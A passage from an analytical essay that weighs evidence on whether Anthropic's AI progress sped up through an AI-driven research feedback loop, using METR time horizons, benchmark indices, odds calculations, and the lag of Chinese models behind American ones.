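That was a large revision for one model, and METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker said the team was "increasingly nervous about the measurements", according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. The table shows where the horizon would be at the end of 2026 for three starting points and two growth rates.

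| Opus 4.6's true horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 15 hours | 35 hours |
| 12 hours | 35 hours | 78 hours |
| 66 hours | 190 hours | 430 hours |

The old forecast of 24 hours was too low unless METR had greatly overestimated Opus 4.6 and growth had slowed to its old pace, both at once. So Cotra was right to raise it, although the table gives less support for raising it as far as 100 hours. She also had evidence besides METR's estimate. Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least sometimes, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

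Other people read the same results more cautiously. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, pointed out that Opus 4.6 was on the existing trend when measured by the 80% horizon instead. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing power they devote to reinforcement learning.

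In May, forecasters made the same kind of mistake as Cotra. According to gentic.news' *Superforecasters Predicted 3-4h AI Task Horizons by Year-End*, a group with strong track records expected the longest 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. Mythos reached that range later in May.

Cotra suggests that the time horizon might soon rise much faster without an equally large change in ability. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but a project that takes months usually consists of smaller jobs that different people can do. An AI system that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks and divide up larger projects might therefore be able to work on projects of almost any length. She doubts this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. But if it works for many software projects, the time horizon could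 rise sharply just after models learn to do 80-hour tasks.

As Cotra had expected, METR had trouble building tasks long enough to measure the best models, so its results over the following months couldn't show whether the new forecast was right.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for more data avoids false alarms but can take a long time. Epoch AI dates the ECI's first acceleration to April 2024, in an analysis that uses data up to December 2025. METR mentioned a possible speed-up sooner, in its original report in March 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that suggestion rested on only six models, and the stronger evidence came with the revised task set in January 2026. By then, the faster pace had lasted well over a year.

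A delay like that matters more if progress keeps speeding up. Suppose progress doubles to 30 points a year and a government waits twelve months for a clear result. In that time the best models gain 30 points, instead of the 15 they would have gained at the old pace. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the tasks they can complete become 64 times as long, instead of eight times. In a takeoff, where progress keeps getting faster, the models would gain even more.

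One can instead adjust one's estimate a little as each result comes in. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that progress has doubled from 15 to 30 points a year and an 80% chance that it hasn't changed. With the errors calculated above, three months of data showing a slope of 30 should raise the 20% to 28%, while a slope of 15 should lower it to 14%. With six months of data, the same slopes should move the 20% to 69% and 3%. Three months of data therefore justify a small change in the estimate, which may be enough reason to take simple precautions such as collecting better measurements.

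Waiting doesn't always produce better evidence, either. Anthropic's August risk report was less confident than earlier ones about the size of the speed-up because the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026). METR later concluded that the report's public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Models that improve faster outgrow tests sooner, so an acceleration can make progress harder to measure.

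## How to weigh the indicators together

Several causes could make Anthropic's models improve faster, and most indicators would look much the same whatever the cause. Counting the rising indicators is therefore a poor way to judge whether a feedback loop has started. It is more useful to work out what we would expect to see under each explanation and focus on the differences.

### What each explanation predicts

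Progress may have followed a steady trend and only looked faster because of measurement problems. A company may have had a one-off gain from a new training method or a larger training run. Its inputs, such as computing power and staff, may have started to grow faster. Or there may be a feedback loop, in which AI helps researchers produce better models, which then help more with research. In the table, asterisks mark the rows that best distinguish these explanations.

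| Indicator | Steady trend | One-off gain | Faster inputs | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of a benchmark index over several years* | Same as before | Steeper for a time, then the old slope | Steeper while inputs keep growing faster | Keeps getting steeper unless something holds it back |
| Time horizon | Constant doubling time | Shorter doubling time for a while | Shorter doubling time | Doubling time keeps shrinking |
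| Growth in computing power* | Unchanged | Unchanged, apart from perhaps one large run | Faster | Can stay unchanged |
| AI's contribution to research* | Small | Small | Small | Large, and grows before the scores do |
| Other companies with good agents* | No change | Speed up only once they have the method | Speed up only if their inputs do | Speed up as well |
| Cyber and mathematical firsts | Come in bursts | Come in bursts | Come in bursts | Come in bursts |
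| Release dates | Any pattern | Any pattern | Any pattern | Any pattern |
| Chip rents | Usually fall | Usually fall | Rise if supply can't keep up | Rise |
| Revenue | Grows as AI spreads | Grows as AI spreads | Grows as AI spreads | May grow faster |
| Lag of Chinese models | Steady | Widens until Chinese companies copy the method | Widens | Widens unless Chinese companies can copy the results |

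More than one explanation can be true. METR thinks that something other than AI helped start Anthropic's speed-up and that AI now sustains it, which would be a one-off gain followed by a feedback loop.

It takes a long time to tell from the slope whether a speed-up comes from a loop or from a one-off gain such as the expansion of reinforcement learning, but that expansion may be almost over. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026. After growing elevenfold, that share could not double again, so if its growth caused the speed-up, progress should slow in 2027.

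A loop also requires AI to contribute a great deal to research, and Cotra estimated how much. Progress comes from both better methods and larger training runs, so doubling it through methods alone would require them to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding methods, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra thinks Anthropic's researchers may now need a roughly tenfold uplift.

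Anthropic's staff report about that much, but Kwa's estimate for the spring was only 2.5. By Cotra's reasoning, an uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress just 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast if methods account for half to two thirds of that progress. Unless uplift has risen a good deal since the spring, AI therefore explains less than half of a doubling, and something else must explain the rest of Anthropic's speed-up.

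### Three tests of weight

Even an observation that distinguishes between the explanations may deserve little weight. How much it deserves depends partly on how directly the indicator measures capability, how easily it changes for other reasons, and whether it repeats evidence we have already counted.

A solved cyber range or a computer-checked proof measures capability almost directly. The number of published software flaws is a less direct measure, and revenue is less direct still. Benchmark indices measure performance on well-specified work fairly directly, but not judgement. None of these indicators explains why models have improved. A rough record of how researchers spend their time can be more useful for that than a precise score.

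Choosing different tests is one of the easiest ways to change a result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026. The model roughly matched two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance and included two that are not public. On one of these, PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three mathematics contests, the two models were within three points of each other because both scored close to full marks.

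The easiest problem to miss is that indicators can repeat the same evidence. The ECI and METR's time horizon overlap so much that together they count for little more than either alone. Commentary can also repeat evidence. After METR's inspection of Anthropic, Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all moved towards expecting a faster takeoff, but they were responding to the same report, so their agreement does not provide three new reasons to expect one.

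METR's overall verdict combines the public AECI chart with the redacted evidence, so a reader who gives the chart and the verdict full weight counts the chart twice. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least shows readers where they have to rely on its judgement.

### A calculation with odds

A simple calculation shows how much double counting can matter. Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 3 that Anthropic has a feedback loop rather than a one-off gain. We then multiply the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. A factor of 3 means the observation is three times as likely with a loop as with a one-off gain, and a factor below 1 counts against a loop. The starting odds and the factors are illustrative.

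| Evidence | Factor | Odds of a loop | Chance of a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| Slope doubles and stays there for a year | 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Faster growth in training compute ruled out | 1.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| No speed-up at another company | 0.7 | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |

The odds of a loop are now about even, at 51%. A second index that also doubled adds little evidence if it covers mostly the same models and tests as the first. Given that the first index doubled, the second might have a 95% chance of doubling with a loop and a 90% chance with a one-off gain. We would then multiply the odds by 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises the chance of a loop from 51% to 53%. Treating the second index as independent would mean multiplying by 3 again, which would wrongly give odds of about 3 to 1, or a 76% chance of a loop.

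The result depends on the starting odds too. With the same three factors, starting odds of 1 to 9 lead to a probability of 26%, and even odds lead to 76%, so people who agree about all the evidence can still disagree about the conclusion. The calculation also leaves out a third possible explanation, faster growth in other inputs, such as the chips Anthropic uses for experiments. Including it would lower the chance that a loop alone explains the speed-up.

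OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have capable agents, and neither has clearly sped up in the way Anthropic has. The factor is still as high as 0.7 because a loop could start at one company before the others. Ryan Greenblatt expected a difference between the companies before these results came out. In April, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he guessed that AI was speeding up Google DeepMind much less, because its models were substantially worse at coding and its staff probably used AI less well. He also thought Anthropic's public models might be better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind still have not sped up once their agents are as good as Anthropic's were in October 2026, the factor should be much lower.

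A later speed-up at those companies would not prove that a loop was responsible, because methods also spread between developers. Epoch AI notes, for example, that a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. The most informative result would be a speed-up that followed each company's adoption of better agents, whether or not the company had also adopted a new training method.

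### The lag between American and Chinese models

If a loop is running only at American companies, Chinese models should fall further and further behind American ones. This comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers also say that their own models speed up their research, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes.

The lag is not clearly widening so far. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range from 4 to 14. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that this Chinese model from June was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six months. Some of the decrease may come from a change in the tests, since the later assessment left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

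The lag appears shorter in cyber tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AISI put leading open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap is larger on long attacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step practice network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

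News reports were much more dramatic. Business Today (2026) quoted Stanford University's AI Index as finding that the performance gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of front-end coding. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index at the time but had dropped to ninth by September. China's lag will look shorter in a comparison made just after a major Chinese release than in one made just before it.

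The most recent estimates of the lag are still close to the average. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave about seven months and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gave six and a half. ChinaTalk's figure comes from Epoch AI, so it is not a separate measurement. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.

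A lag measured in months would also change slowly after an American speed-up. Suppose China is seven months behind and both countries' best models gain 15 index points a year. Suppose American progress then doubles to 30 points a year while Chinese progress stays at 15.

| Time since the American speed-up | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 8.8 | 7 |
| 7 months | 17.5 | 7 |
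| 12 months | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 24 months | 38.8 | 15.5 |

For the first seven months after the speed-up, the lag does not change, because Chinese models are still reaching scores that American models passed before it. The gap in points doubles over the same period, so it is the better early signal. If Chinese companies copied every American advance seven months later, the lag would stay at seven months and the gap would settle at 17.5 points.

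The gap between open and closed models can look different in months than in capability scores, even without a speed-up. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, have been four months behind closed ones on average but 8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier usually takes almost seven months to gain 8 points. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so an open model can match a closed one from four months ago and still be far behind the latest. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each group and measure the distance between the lines, so that single releases affect the result less.

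The steady lag of Chinese models behind American ones is weak evidence against a loop at Anthropic. The public American frontier was still gaining about 15 points a year in the summer of 2026, so no public acceleration had occurred that could widen the lag. Anthropic's speed-up is clearest in models it has not released. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lag to account for models that American companies keep internal, but nobody outside those companies can check whether that extra lead is growing. Anthropic's pause in releasing new frontier models could shrink the public lag while the internal one grows.

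### Distillation and chip controls

Chinese companies can keep up partly because they train on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American companies should be 13 months ahead on past trends because they have about 16 times as much computing power. The institute estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about six and a half months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, though Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, has said its gains came from its own changes to the model's design.

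American companies have recently made distillation harder. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90–99%. At OpenAI, testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. If they don't, the lag could double to about 13 months. In the example above, doubled American progress would take about 19 months to produce the same lag.

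Chip controls could have a similar effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that a rule in force since 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly because of the defences against distillation.

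If the lag widens in 2027, it will therefore be hard to attribute the change to an American loop. Comparing Chinese companies that rent chips abroad with those that don't would help, as would looking at European developers, who face the same defences against distillation but not the same limits on chips. If all of them fell behind at the same rate, a faster American frontier would be a better explanation than chip controls. But that result still wouldn't show whether the Americans had sped up because of AI or because of their own spending.

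### Forecasts made before the results

A forecast made before the results can't have been adjusted to fit them. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's central estimates imply that by October AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by about 70%, more than twice the top of Greenblatt's range.

Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low for Anthropic, but this isn't certain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller rise, it multiplied progress by about 1.2, which is within Greenblatt's range. His forecast may have been about right for Anthropic's rivals, even if AI caused all of their speedup. Google DeepMind's index rose 30% faster after April, and OpenAI's rose only about 10–20% faster than the public trend.

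In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt also expected progress in 2026 to benefit from a substantial increase in training compute, mostly for pretraining, with large returns. METR found no acceleration in the growth of training compute at Anthropic, so any such increase there only continued the old trend. But his prediction shows that an informed observer could expect faster progress without a strong feedback loop, which is one reason not to give a doubled slope a factor much larger than 3.

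Other forecasters were also too cautious, including the AI Futures Project on Anthropic's speed-up and the group that predicted the longest 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. These misses are some evidence that common assumptions about AI progress were too conservative. But they are not independent, because many forecasters use the same trends and read each other's work. Surprising results also attract more attention than accurate forecasts.

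Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's speed-up came several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, but Naam found that the same scenario greatly overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could complete reliably. A model can speed up research before it can do long projects alone, so a forecast can be right about one and wrong about the other.

A larger speed-up would be harder to explain without AI. In a study of forecasts, METR (2025) chose a threefold increase in the pace of progress as a level that might indicate transformative effects on research, because even the existing pace required investment to grow at a rate that might be unsustainable. Anthropic measured a doubling, which is below that level, although METR's range for it extends to threefold.

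Greenblatt's forecast was too low, perhaps because AI helped Anthropic's researchers more than he thought possible, or perhaps because part of the speed-up came from something other than AI. The published data do not show which explanation is right, because they are much stronger evidence of the faster pace than of its cause.
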